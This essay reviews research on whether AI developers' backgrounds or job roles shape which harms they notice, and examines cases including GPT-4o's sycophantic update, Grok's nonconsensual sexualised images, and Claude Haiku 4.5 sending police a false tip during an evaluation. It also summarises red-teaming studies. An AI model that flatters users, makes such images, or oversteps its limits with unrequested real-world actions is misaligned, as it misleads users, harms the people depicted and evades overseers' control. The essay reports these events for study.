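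Comparing how the same team treats different risks is a better test because its makeup stays the same. Holstein's interviewees said their teams searched for security flaws in advance but usually dealt with unfairness only after a complaint. Most also said their organisations did not generally reward work on fairness, and only 21% of survey respondents said their team gave it high priority. The contrast fits the role effect, since companies had made security part of the job. Training could also contribute, if engineers learn to look for security flaws as students but seldom learn to look for unfairness.

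Holstein's results also show a limit to the role effect. The researchers had sought out teams whose products had attracted bad publicity, and many interviewees had put considerable effort into fairness, sometimes in their own time. They still struggled to predict which groups their products would fail. Better incentives would give them more time to look for these failures, but not the knowledge they need to recognize, for example, a Taiwanese celebrity.

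The IBM interviews can't settle whether the makeup of developers shapes which risks they notice. An internal committee did not allow the researchers to collect participants' age or gender, so they could not compare men with women or younger developers with older ones. Everyone worked for the same company, which had its own AI ethics board. All had experience dealing with risks, so they were probably more alert to them than the average developer. They still gave wider harms a low priority, so other developers may do so too, but we can't tell how much of that low priority comes from the job.

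The questions may have exaggerated the role effect as well. Lee and colleagues asked developers to rank risks by their importance "for this particular AI agent", which invites an answer about the product. The same person might rank job loss much higher if asked what mattered most for society. The interviewer was also an IBM employee, and people may give a colleague the reasons their employer would approve of.

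*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (Olson, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to comparing makeup with role. The survey covered 217 software practitioners in many countries and industries. Women, people of colour and disabled people reported ethical problems in their employer's software more often than others did, as the makeup explanation predicts. Employers' priorities also mattered. Of the 22 respondents whose employer put deadlines first, 14 said this interfered with ethical considerations, as did 14 of the 25 whose employer put investors first. Those whose employer put quality first reported significantly less interference.

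The survey cannot separate the effect of gender from that of ethnicity or country. The two largest groups were white men from richer countries in the "Global North" (62 people) and Black women from the "Global South" (61), many of them South African. Women and Black respondents were also more likely to say that their employer had discussed ethics when they joined and that colleagues valued their opinions on it, so the groups' workplaces may have differed as much as their backgrounds. Olson and colleagues suggest that South African business culture, which gives more weight to the community, could explain part of the result.

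For now, the role effect is the better explanation of why developers give known harms a low priority or fail to act on them, because developers in several countries and kinds of organisation describe the same pressures. It is much less certain whether the role effect also explains what they fail to notice, since people cannot tell an interviewer about a harm that has never occurred to them. The explanation could also become impossible to disprove, because whatever developers attend to, someone can say afterwards that it must have been part of their job. Researchers could avoid this by recording each team's targets, bonuses and performance measures before asking anyone about risks.

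The makeup of a company's leadership might also affect which risks developers notice by shaping their jobs. Executives who share a blind spot may pass it on to everyone below them through the targets they set. Interviews with developers alone would then make the job look like the whole explanation.

### A study that could separate the explanations

To separate the effect of the job from the effect of who does it, researchers would have to vary the two independently. They could recruit developers from several companies, along with people who wouldn't pass the usual hiring filters, and give everyone the same product description and technical briefing. Within each background, they would randomly assign half of the participants to prepare the product for launch, with a bonus for meeting the deadline. The other half would earn a bonus for each serious harm they found.

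Everyone would first write down what could go wrong, without seeing a list. They would then rank a common set of risks and decide whether to delay the launch. Judges would assess the harms without knowing who had written each answer, and they would include people likely to use the product or suffer from its faults.

If the role matters most, answers should differ between the two assignments but vary little by background within each. If background matters most, people from different backgrounds should name different harms even with the same incentive. Background could also have more effect on whether people notice a harm, while the bonus has more effect on whether they decide to delay the launch.

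The study would have to be large. If 30% of one group and 40% of another would name a particular harm, researchers would need about 360 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is roughly ten times the number in the IBM study.

A bonus for an afternoon's work is also a much weaker incentive than a career, so a trial inside companies would be a useful addition. If more developers volunteered to spend six months looking for harms than a company had places for, it could draw lots to decide who went first. Outside researchers could record the volunteers' gender, nationality and training, withhold the answers from the employer, and compare those who had moved with those still waiting. The researchers should question the developers again after their return to product work. If the developers soon stopped noticing the extra harms, the job was probably the cause,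 whereas a lasting change would suggest socialisation.

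## Experiments on whether different people notice different things

A field experiment on about 400 machine-learning engineers comes closest to separating the effects of developers' backgrounds from those of their working conditions. In *Biased Programmers?* (2020), Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave every engineer the same job but randomly varied the data, advice and rewards.

### Biased programmers or biased data

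Each engineer had to write an algorithm that predicted people's scores on a mathematics test from the kind of information found in a job application. The engineers then applied their algorithms to 20,000 people who were not in the training data, which produced 8.2 million predictions. These people had taken part in the OECD's international survey of adult skills, so the researchers knew their real scores. The researchers also compared the predictions for applicants who were identical except for gender.

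About 80% of the engineers were taking a university machine-learning course and did the task as graded homework. These students had 1.2 years of work experience on average, and 31% had worked as software engineers for a well-known company. The other engineers were freelancers with nearly four years' experience on average. Of all the engineers, 71% were men, 52% were East Asian, 28% white, 15% Indian and about 5% Black or Latino.

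Some engineers received representative data, and the rest received a skewed sample that matched stereotypes about who is good at mathematics and disadvantaged women.

| Training data | Advice | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skewed | None | Baseline for the other groups |
| Representative | None | Less bias, and more hours of work |
| Skewed | A reminder that algorithms can be biased | More accurate predictions, but mostly not through less bias |
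| Skewed | The reminder and a plain-language guide to correcting skewed data | Less bias among engineers who understood the guide, but worse algorithms overall than with the reminder alone |

Rewards also varied within each group. Under the plan that Cowgill and Dell'Acqua registered in 2019, each student had one of two accuracy thresholds for passing and could earn one of two amounts of extra credit. Freelancers competed for prizes and bonuses. All the rewards depended on accuracy for a representative population, so engineers with skewed data had a good reason to correct it.

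Most of the bias in the predictions came from the skewed data. About a third of the benefit of better data came from engineers working harder and responding more to rewards. The researchers' explanation is that an extra hour of work achieves more when the data are good.

Cowgill and colleagues found no evidence that female or minority engineers wrote less biased code. They also found no evidence that engineers did so if they had low scores on a test of implicit bias, which measures how readily people associate men rather than women with careers. These results count against the simplest version of the claim that developers' makeup affects which risks get noticed, in which a woman who receives data that disadvantages women notices the problem and corrects it.

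The evidence about identity is weaker than the evidence about data, because the researchers could assign data and rewards at random but not gender or ethnicity. The women may have differed from the men in experience or ability, which could have hidden an effect of gender. With only about 115 women and 20 Black or Latino engineers, the experiment could also have missed a small difference. An engineer could have noticed that the data were skewed but not known how to correct them, and the finished algorithm would not show this.

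The researchers also supplied the data, whereas developers at a company often choose or collect it themselves. People with different backgrounds might choose differently, so a team's makeup could still affect bias through the data, even if it has no effect on what engineers do with the data they receive.

VentureBeat misinterpreted the paper and later corrected the headline and text of its article, but the web address still describes white men as "the worst at reducing ai bias".

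### Why it matters whether people make the same errors

No demographic group wrote less biased code than another, but engineers in the same group tended to make similar errors. The pattern was strongest for gender, and two men's errors were especially likely to be similar. Averaging a man's predictions with a woman's therefore gave more accurate results than averaging two men's.

Averaging two engineers' predictions helps because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose their errors have the same variance, a measure of spread. If the errors are uncorrelated, averaging halves the variance. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging reduces the variance by only a quarter, and if they are identical, averaging doesn't reduce it at all.

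But averaging cannot remove an error that everyone makes in the same direction. If every algorithm underestimated women because of the same skewed data, the average would underestimate them too, so a mixed pair can be more accurate without being fairer. The engineers also never worked together, since the researchers only combined their finished predictions. Colleagues might explain their reasoning to each other and do better, or defer to the most confident person and do worse.

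Similarity among group members can matter much more when the group is looking for harms, because the group catches a harm if even one member notices it. Suppose ten people review a product and each misses 40% of its harms. If their misses are independent, the chance that all ten miss a particular harm is 0.4 to the power of ten, or about 0.01%.

Suppose instead that 10% of the harms are invisible to everyone in the group, and that each reviewer misses a third of the rest. Each reviewer still misses 40% (the invisible 10%, plus a third of the remaining 90%), so testing them one at a time would not distinguish them from the independent reviewers. But all ten together miss about 10% of the harms, roughly a thousand times as many as the independent reviewers miss.

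Adding an eleventh similar reviewer would hardly help. But if the group replaced one member with an outsider who also missed 40% of harms, independently of the others, it would miss only about 4%. Even an outsider who missed 60% would reduce the figure to 6%. The benefit is smaller in a team of two, where similar reviewers would miss 20% of harms and a mixed pair would miss 16%.

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows what share of harms is invisible to a typical group of developers. The calculation also assumes that colleagues listen to the outsider, which Longino thought no community could take for granted. The outsider also has to differ from the group in a way that is relevant to the harms. If spotting them requires knowledge of employment law, a woman with the same training as her male colleagues would probably miss them too.

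Similar people may make similar errors partly because the same things surprise them. In *There must be an error here!*, Ferman and Finamor (2025) tested how surprise affects checking, using a coding task for applicants for research jobs at an international economic organisation. They designed the task so that a simple mistake gave some applicants an expected result and others an unexpected one. Applicants were 20% more likely to detect the mistake when the result was unexpected.

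The experiment suggests how a team could miss a problem because its members share an assumption. For example, if everyone expects speech recognition to work poorly for a certain accent, nobody may check whether a high error rate for that accent comes from a fault they could fix. However, the experiment did not compare people from different backgrounds.

### Which outputs people rate as harmful

AI companies pay people to judge whether a model's outputs are harmful, and use the ratings to test and train the model. Many people rate the same output, so researchers can compare their judgements. Raters have an easier task than developers, who must work out where to look for problems, but raters still have to recognise what is wrong with an output.

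Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Whose View of Safety?*, recruited 637 raters in roughly equal numbers from 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. The raters judged AI-generated images from a set of 1,000, each shown with the prompt that produced it. They rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it. The table shows how likely a rater from one group was to give a higher score than a rater from another, where 50% means no difference.

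| Comparison | Harm to the rater | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| A woman scores higher than a man | 55% | 52% |
| A Black rater scores higher than a white rater | 57% | 53% |
| A rater aged 18–27 scores higher than one aged 44 or over | 50.3% | 50.2% |

The differences are small, and those for gender and ethnicity shrink by more than half when raters consider harm to other people. Many raters evidently recognised that an image could harm someone else even if it did not trouble them. A company could therefore gain some of the benefit of a more varied group of raters just by asking about harm to others.

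Small differences can still change decisions. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters, about the number companies use, and looked for images that one group would probably flag and everyone else would probably pass. Of the 450 images that concerned bias, panels of Black, South Asian or Latino raters each flagged 24 to 28 such images, or about 6%. The effect on ordinary images would probably be smaller, because the researchers chose images that earlier raters had disagreed about.

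*Just a strange pic* (2025) tested whether women rate images as more harmful because more of the images demean women. It removed 350 images that were sexual or related to gender, and the difference in ratings stayed almost the same. Familiarity with a particular harm is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation, and women may also be somewhat more inclined to call any image harmful.

Individual differences matter far more than group averages. In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful it would be for an AI system to receive each of 150 requests. The content of the requests explained 27% of the variation in ratings. Raters' demographic and psychological traits explained only 2%, or 7% when the researchers included combinations of traits, such as education with empathy. This comparison somewhat understates the importance of traits, because the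 requests ranged from innocuous to extreme, so most of the variation was bound to come from the requests.

Men and more educated people gave lower harm ratings, while people who had experienced abuse online gave higher ones. AI developers are mostly male and highly educated, so they might rate harms slightly lower than the public does. But two developers chosen at random would probably differ from each other by more than developers as a group differ from the public.

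### Specialists compared with a varied crowd

Training could matter more than background, but two studies of raters suggest opposite conclusions. In *DICES Dataset* (2023), Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues had 123 Americans rate the safety of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot. They discarded the ratings of 19 people who seemed careless, then compared the majority view of the rest with the judgement of in-house safety experts. In 30% of the conversations the experts saw a problem and the majority did not, while the reverse was true in 4%.

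Rastogi and colleagues found that raters trained in a company's safety policy missed many biased images that a varied crowd considered harmful. Two automated safety filters missed many of them too.

The way the researchers combined people's ratings explains some of the contradiction. Aroyo and colleagues used a majority vote, which discards a problem that 40% of raters noticed. Rastogi and colleagues took the higher of each rater's two scores, which makes the crowd look more sensitive. They also prioritized images that most of the policy raters had already passed, which made the policy raters look worse than they would on typical images.

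So neither study shows whether specialists or a varied crowd notice more harm overall. Rastogi and colleagues also did not know the policy raters' backgrounds, so they could not tell whether those raters missed bias because of their training or because of who they were. Both studies show how easily a company can lose what its raters notice. If two people on a panel of five see a racist stereotype and the company follows the majority, recruiting those two people makes no difference to the decision.

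### People who search for harms

Red teaming is closer to noticing a risk than rating is, because testers have to make an AI system misbehave before they can report a problem. In *STAR* (2024), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether a tester's background helps. They had 225 people try to make a chatbot break safety rules and 286 people judge the resulting conversations. Some testers had to get the chatbot to produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group, such as Black women. Members of the target group made half of these attacks, and other people made the rest.

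This design addresses part of the problem that limited Cowgill's results. Researchers can't change a person's gender, but they can choose whether to ask that person to look for a harm that affects their own group.

| Measure | Members of the target group | Other people |
|---|---|---|
| Testers made the chatbot break the intended rule | 26% | 29% |
| Testers made the chatbot break any rule | 41% | 35% |
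| Judges said the chatbot had produced hate speech | 50% | 41% |
| Judges said the chatbot had produced stereotypes | 44% | 41% |

Only the difference for hate speech was statistically significant. Belonging to the target group made people more likely to recognise hate speech in a finished conversation, but did not clearly make them better at getting the chatbot to produce it. Getting a chatbot to produce harmful output is partly a technical skill, and many testers from outside a group probably know the common insults and stereotypes about it.

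The judges' written explanations are better evidence that people notice different things. Members of the target group more often objected to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. Other judges more often objected when the chatbot failed to challenge something offensive the user had written. Each group seems to have caught problems that the other tended to let pass, so using both would catch more than using either alone.

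Instructions affected what testers looked for much more than identity did. Gender and racial bias were the main themes of 42% of the conversations in the STAR sample, because the researchers had told testers to look for them. Two earlier exercises gave looser instructions, and the figures were about 6% in Anthropic's and about 3% in the one at the hacking conference DEF CON. Those exercises also had different participants, but that can hardly explain such a large gap. The gap supports the role effect, since people found what their task directed them to find.

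Many red teams may not be using either kind of variety. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with 22 people who worked on red teaming for language models. None had collaborated on it with an expert from outside computer science.

Testing for harms against their own group can also hurt the people recruited to do it. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), people stereotyped for attending regional universities in South Korea tried to make language models express those stereotypes. They became more distressed and more conscious of stigma, and they thought less of their group, although their personal self-esteem stayed the same. A company that relies on such testers is asking them to take on a burden their colleagues don't have.

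### Attitudes and the intention to correct bias

People who notice a harm also differ in whether they want to do anything about it. For *'It wasn't me'* (2024), Román Almánzar, Grüning and Edinger-Schons surveyed 263 programmers in the United States. They randomly gave each programmer one of two short texts. One said experts agreed that programmers share responsibility for bias in AI, and the other said experts agreed that the responsibility lay elsewhere. The programmers then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with statements such as "I will take corrective action to prevent further harm to marginalized groups".

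Those who had read that programmers were responsible averaged 5.36, compared with 4.72 for the others. The difference came almost entirely from programmers who were relatively comfortable with inequality between social groups. They averaged 5.02 after reading that programmers were responsible and 3.71 after reading the other text. Programmers who favoured equality averaged 5.70 and 5.61 respectively.

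Women were more egalitarian than men on average, but the texts had about the same effect on both. If the same is true at work, managers could have more influence by telling programmers that bias is their responsibility than by changing the team's gender balance, at least on the people least inclined to act.

The experiment is a weak guide to behaviour, however. The programmers took about five minutes to read a text and answer questions that closely echoed it, and none had to give up time or miss a deadline to correct anything. No group read a neutral text, so Román Almánzar and colleagues couldn't tell whether one text increased programmers' sense of responsibility or the other made them feel free to ignore it.

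### What scientists and inventors choose to work on

The clearest evidence that the makeup of a field can affect which problems get attention comes from outside AI. In *Who do we invent for?* (2021), Koning, Samila and Ferguson used software to analyse the text of American biomedical patents filed between 1976 and 2010. Patents from all-female teams were 35% more likely to focus on women's health than patents from all-male teams. The difference persisted over decades and across areas of research. The researchers concluded that thousands of inventions for women were never made partly because so few inventors were women.

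The researchers could not assign inventors to teams at random. Women who already cared about women's health may have been more likely to become inventors, or employers may have steered women inventors towards the subject. The link between women inventors and work on women's health still suggests that who works in a field affects what it produces, but it doesn't show that any woman who joined would have the same effect.

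*Undergraduate Gender Diversity and the Direction of Scientific Research* is closer to a natural experiment. Francesca Truffa and Ashley Wong studied 76 all-male American universities that began admitting women between 1960 and 1990. Because the universities changed in different years, the researchers could compare those that had just changed with those that had not yet. Research on gender-related topics rose by more than 40% after women arrived.

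Universities did not choose at random when to admit women, and one that was ready to admit them might also have been ready to study them. But a difference in timing is harder to explain by individual career choices than a difference between male and female inventors. The result also suggests that researchers' attention can depend on the people around them. Admitting women may have affected what existing staff studied as well as whom the universities later hired.

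The choice of what to study affects which risks get noticed, because people who never study a subject are unlikely to discover its dangers. A medical team that tests a drug only on men will not find a side effect that occurs only in women. Similarly, an AI company that never studies how teenagers use its chatbot may not learn that some become dependent on it.

In other respects the comparison is weak. Male inventors knew that women had health problems, so the lack of inventions often reflects low priority rather than a failure to notice. Scientists and inventors also usually have more freedom to choose their subject than a developer on a product team. An AI developer who wonders about risks to teenagers may have no time, data or permission to investigate. The evidence from patents and universities therefore applies best to AI researchers who set their own agenda, and to the founders and executives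 who decide what everyone else works on.

### Adding different people or using cheaper measures

Developers themselves often say that mixed teams help. De Souza Santos, Baldassarre and Magalhaes interviewed 25 people on four AI projects at a software company in Brazil and Portugal for *The Role of Team Diversity in AI Systems Development* (2026). The interviewees said that diversity had helped their teams identify bias, empathize with users and question assumptions. But the researchers did not compare the teams' products with those of more uniform teams, and people may more easily remember times when a colleague's background helped than times when it made no difference.

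In Cowgill's experiment, better data reduced bias but the engineers' identity did not, so a company with a limited budget should probably improve its data first. That is cheap if a representative dataset already exists, but collecting one can cost much more than hiring another engineer. Someone also has to notice that the existing data are skewed, and a more varied team might help with that.

Reminders took very little effort to give, and they made predictions more accurate. The improvement came mainly from lower variance, so they probably encouraged more careful work without making engineers much better at correcting bias. Technical guidance reduced bias when engineers understood it, but most did not follow it. A company might get better results by giving the guidance to a few specialists or building the correction into the software its developers already use.

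A newer approach is to simulate different people instead of recruiting them. In *PersonaTeaming* (2025), researchers had a language model adopt different personas while it looked for ways to make other AI systems misbehave. Its attacks succeeded about 45% more often than those of an existing automated method when it used personas of expert testers. With personas of ordinary users, the attacks became more varied but succeeded less often than the existing method's. The researchers warn that the personas can be stereotypical and are "still far from capturing actual, diverse human expertise".

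Simulation may work better as a starting point for real people's brainstorming. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026), in *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, used language models to play people a chatbot might affect, including some its developers could easily forget. They then asked 11 teams of young chatbot users from non-Western countries to think of risks. Teams that started with the simulated people's list identified 21.1 risks on average, compared with 15.6 for teams that started with a list written by AI practitioners. The former also named more systemic risks, which practitioners often find harder to spot.

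With only 11 teams, the size of the difference is uncertain, and a longer list of risks is not necessarily a better one. But every team consisted of the same kind of people, so the starting list probably caused much of the difference. If a company consults the public but has its developers write the starting list, the public may overlook some of the same risks as the developers.

None of these measures does quite what an outsider does in the example of the ten reviewers. Suppose a general reminder made each of the ten similar reviewers more careful, so that they missed a quarter of the visible harms instead of a third. Each would then miss 32.5% of all harms instead of 40%, which would look like a clear success in a test of individuals. The group would still miss about 10%, because being more careful would not help them see the harms that are invisible to them all. A reminder that named those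 harms could reduce that figure, but somebody would have to notice them first.

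## Four cases of harms missed or caught late

Experimenters usually decide in advance which harms there are to find, but companies have to discover them while building and selling a product. In four cases between 2017 and 2026, a company either learned of a harm late or heard warnings and went ahead anyway. The same questions apply to each case: who suffered, who noticed first, whether anyone inside the company had warned of the harm, and whether the developers' makeup explains the failure better than their data, tests or incentives do.

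### Face analysis and darker-skinned women

In spring 2017, Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested three commercial products that classify a photographed face as male or female. Most existing collections of test photographs contained few darker-skinned people, so Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden (*Gender Shades*, 2018). A dermatologist determined the members' skin types. The table shows how often each product was wrong.

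| Company | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 6.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 10.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 12.1% |

The problem is hard to see in the last column. Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the faces but accounted for 61% to 72% of each product's errors.

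Buolamwini has often described how she came to notice such failures as a student at MIT, when face-detection software could not detect her face until she put on a white mask. Her story fits standpoint theory well, including Wylie's point that social location alone is not enough. She encountered the fault because of her skin colour, but she needed technical training and a new set of photographs to show that it was systematic.

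Researchers already knew that facial analysis was less accurate for some groups. Buolamwini and Gebru cite a 2012 study in which face-recognition systems used by American police were less accurate for women, Black people and young adults. In 2015 a US government institute reported that nine gender-classification algorithms did worse on women's faces than on men's. Developers at the three companies could have read both findings. But earlier researchers had not tested skin type and gender together, so nobody had shown how badly the products failed darker-skinned women.

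The usual tests could easily have hidden the failure. One standard collection, designed to be geographically varied, contained photographs of 500 people, of whom only 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. A product that misclassified a third of those women and nobody else would still have been about 98.5% accurate.

It is less clear why the products failed. The companies did not say what data they trained them on. Buolamwini and Gebru ruled out poor photographs as the whole explanation, because the South African pictures were of good and consistent quality and showed the same pattern. On those pictures, every one of Microsoft's errors involved a darker-skinned woman. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may have contained too few people with similar facial features or ways of presenting their gender.

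Developers' nationality might have affected which faces they collected. Earlier research had found that face-recognition systems from Western countries tended to work better on Western faces, and systems from Asian countries on Asian faces. Buolamwini and Gebru included Face++, a Chinese company, partly for this reason. Its product was much better than IBM's at classifying darker-skinned men but almost exactly as bad with darker-skinned women. Developers in the United States and China had therefore made much the same mistake, and a team drawn from both countries might have made it too.

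All three companies responded quickly by releasing new versions. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini then repeated the test in 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% for Microsoft, 4.1% for Face++ and 17% for IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5%.

This contrast suggests that public criticism mattered a good deal. The fault could evidently be corrected within months, far too quickly for a change in the workforce to have been the cause. Of the four cases, this one still best supports the idea that makeup matters, because the person who exposed the harm belonged to the group that suffered it. Her background helps explain why she looked for the problem, but it doesn't explain why the companies hadn't. Gebru's job also complicates the argument, because she worked in the research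 division of Microsoft, whose product she was auditing. The company therefore had at least one employee who knew to look for the problem, but research staff do not usually decide when a product is ready to sell.

### The over-agreeable ChatGPT update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic, meaning too eager to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes how ChatGPT encouraged a user who pretended to have an eating disorder. OpenAI acknowledged possible risks to mental health but did not estimate how many people the update had harmed.

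The fault came from a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model writes responses, the company scores them, and the model becomes more likely to write the kind that score well. The update added a score based on whether users had clicked "thumbs up" or "thumbs down", and people sometimes prefer responses that agree with them. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

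Before the release, OpenAI ran automated tests, and the results generally looked good. A small number of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not specifically report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and models were supposed to avoid it under the company's published guidelines. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance on AI, but this work was not yet part of the pre-release checks.

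Managers therefore had to weigh encouraging numbers against a few people's unease, and they decided to release the update. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call". It finished releasing the update on a Friday, recognised the problem by Sunday from early usage and feedback, and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

The user trial was a poor check for flattery because, like the training, it relied on users' approval. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their approval will flatter them, and they will then approve of it in a trial. The two sources of evidence had correlated errors, as described in the previous section, so their agreement should have reassured OpenAI less than it did.

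People at OpenAI knew about sycophancy but seem to have missed how much harm it could do. The company says that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. A psychiatrist or a crisis counsellor among the testers might have recognised that an odd tone could be dangerous to someone in distress. OpenAI describes its testers as experienced model designers who have "internalized" its guidelines, so they had a good deal in common, whatever their gender or nationality.

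Even so, a more varied group of testers would have needed some way to delay the release. The actual testers' impressions counted for less than measurements, as the engineers' did the night before the *Challenger* launch. Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, allow concerns about a model's behaviour to block a release even when the numbers looked good, and consider letting volunteers try some updates earlier. It did not promise to change who did the testing, but the first two measures should help whoever the testers are. Volunteers might add different points of view, though people who offer to test a chatbot probably like chatbots more than most people do.

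### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn photographs of real people into sexualised images. Grok posted the results publicly without the consent of the people shown, most of whom were women. The New York Times (2026) counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit group, used a statistical model to estimate that Grok had made just over three million sexualised images, a count that also included images of men and children.

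Outsiders had warned of the danger months earlier. In August 2025, fifteen organisations led by the Consumer Federation of America asked the authorities to investigate Grok's image generator, which was then a separate app that made it somewhat harder to use photographs of real people. In December, xAI built image editing into X. Winters (2026), in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, told regulators that the harm resulted from "foreseeable and purposeful choices" by people at the company.

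Safety teams at X had also repeatedly warned management that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The reporters interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI and obtained company documents. X normally found such material by comparing it with a database of known images, which would not catch a newly edited photograph. The safety teams also had trouble working out whom to contact at xAI. Vaughan found that information was similarly scattered at NASA.

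For most of 2025, only two or three people worked on xAI's own safety team, while rivals' teams had dozens. In early December, three senior staff responsible for product safety, AI safety and model behaviour announced that they were leaving. Meanwhile, Musk promoted a new measure of success, the number of seconds users spent talking to Grok. Grok had been far behind ChatGPT in the app rankings. During the scandal it rose into the top ten, and its average daily downloads between 1 and 19 January were 72% higher than in the same period of December.

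The company's response was slow and partial. Futurism reports that Musk's first public comment was a laughing emoji. X later restricted image generation to paying customers, then said it would block sexualised edits of real people where they were illegal. Siddiqui and colleagues found that Americans could still make them in the Grok app afterwards. xAI also began recruiting more safety staff. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *35 State AGs Raise Concerns About Deepfakes with xAI* (2026) reports that by 23 January, authorities in several countries had become involved and 35 state attorneys general had urged xAI to take further steps.

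Musk disputed this account, saying he knew of no naked images of minors generated by Grok, that it refused illegal requests, and that the company immediately fixed any fault people exploited. Much of the evidence about internal warnings comes from anonymous former employees, who may have been unhappy with the company for other reasons. But the outside groups' warning was public, and so was a post on X the previous June, seen more than 27 million times, in which the chatbot had responded to such a request. xAI's managers almost certainly knew this could happen.

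This was therefore not really a blind spot. Differences in strategy and leadership explain the company's conduct much more easily than the gender balance of its engineers, though a mostly male company could still have taken harm to women less seriously. Other large AI companies, whose technical staff are probably also mostly men, had strictly limited sexual images and the editing of pictures of real people.

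The case also suggests that a company's priorities can change its makeup. In spring 2025, xAI asked the staff who helped train Grok to sign a waiver agreeing to work with sexual and disturbing material. Soon afterwards, its human resources department told the team to ask job candidates whether they would be comfortable with explicit content. People who objected most strongly were presumably less likely to join or stay. If a researcher later found that xAI's staff were unusually untroubled by such material, that would not show that their attitudes had led to the product, because the company had partly chosen them to suit it.

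### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had asked the model only to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a form for information about the case.

The tip did little harm. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to officers. Under other circumstances, it could have wasted investigators' time or given a grieving family false hope. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the case among several in which the company's models submitted sensitive forms or worked around restrictions, and describes the real-world impact of these cases as minimal.

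The police objected to the delay as well as to the tip. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic found the tip in its own test records on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October. The company published its account two days later. Most of the delay came before anyone noticed the tip, so it was mainly a failure of monitoring, although Anthropic also took nine days to tell the police once it knew.

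Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's list of actions the model was never to take, which shows that someone at Anthropic had considered what might go wrong. The list barred the model from logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions".

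That gap looks more like a true blind spot than anything in the ChatGPT or Grok cases. The prohibited actions mostly concern accounts, money, privacy and damage to systems, which are the dangers a software engineer would probably think of first. A false statement to a public body does no technical damage, but even a harmless-looking form can start an official process. Someone who had worked for the police, a court or a benefits office might have realised this sooner.

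But this is easy to say in hindsight. The pages were chosen at random, so even a former police officer on the team would not have known that one of them concerned a murder. A rule against submitting any form would have prevented the incident without anyone having to foresee this particular harm. Cautious test design can make up for some gaps in a team's experience, but not all, because someone has to decide which actions need caution.

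The incentives also differ from those at xAI. Anthropic describes itself as an AI safety company. It already sold Claude Haiku 4.5 to businesses, but the false tip came from an internal test, and the staff involved had no obvious commercial reason to ignore it. The role effect might still have contributed if their job was to test whether the model could complete tasks and other people were responsible for checking its effects. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models, and neither measure depends on who works there.

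### The limits of case evidence

Cases can show how a failure happened and rule out some explanations. For example, safety teams at X had warned management about sexualised images, so ignorance cannot be the main explanation for their spread. A survey of developers' attitudes or a count of incidents by category would not reveal this.

Case studies are poor evidence of how common a cause is, because people choose cases in which something went wrong. Suppose a company releases 100 updates, and its testers feel uneasy about 20 of them. Four of the 100 turn out to be harmful, including three of those 20. Anyone who studied only the four failures would find that the testers had sensed a problem in three of them, and might conclude that the company should always hold back an update when testers feel uneasy. Doing so would have delayed 17 harmless updates to stop three harmful ones. That could well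 be worth doing, but the four failures alone would not show how many harmless updates would be delayed. OpenAI has not said how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that proved harmless.

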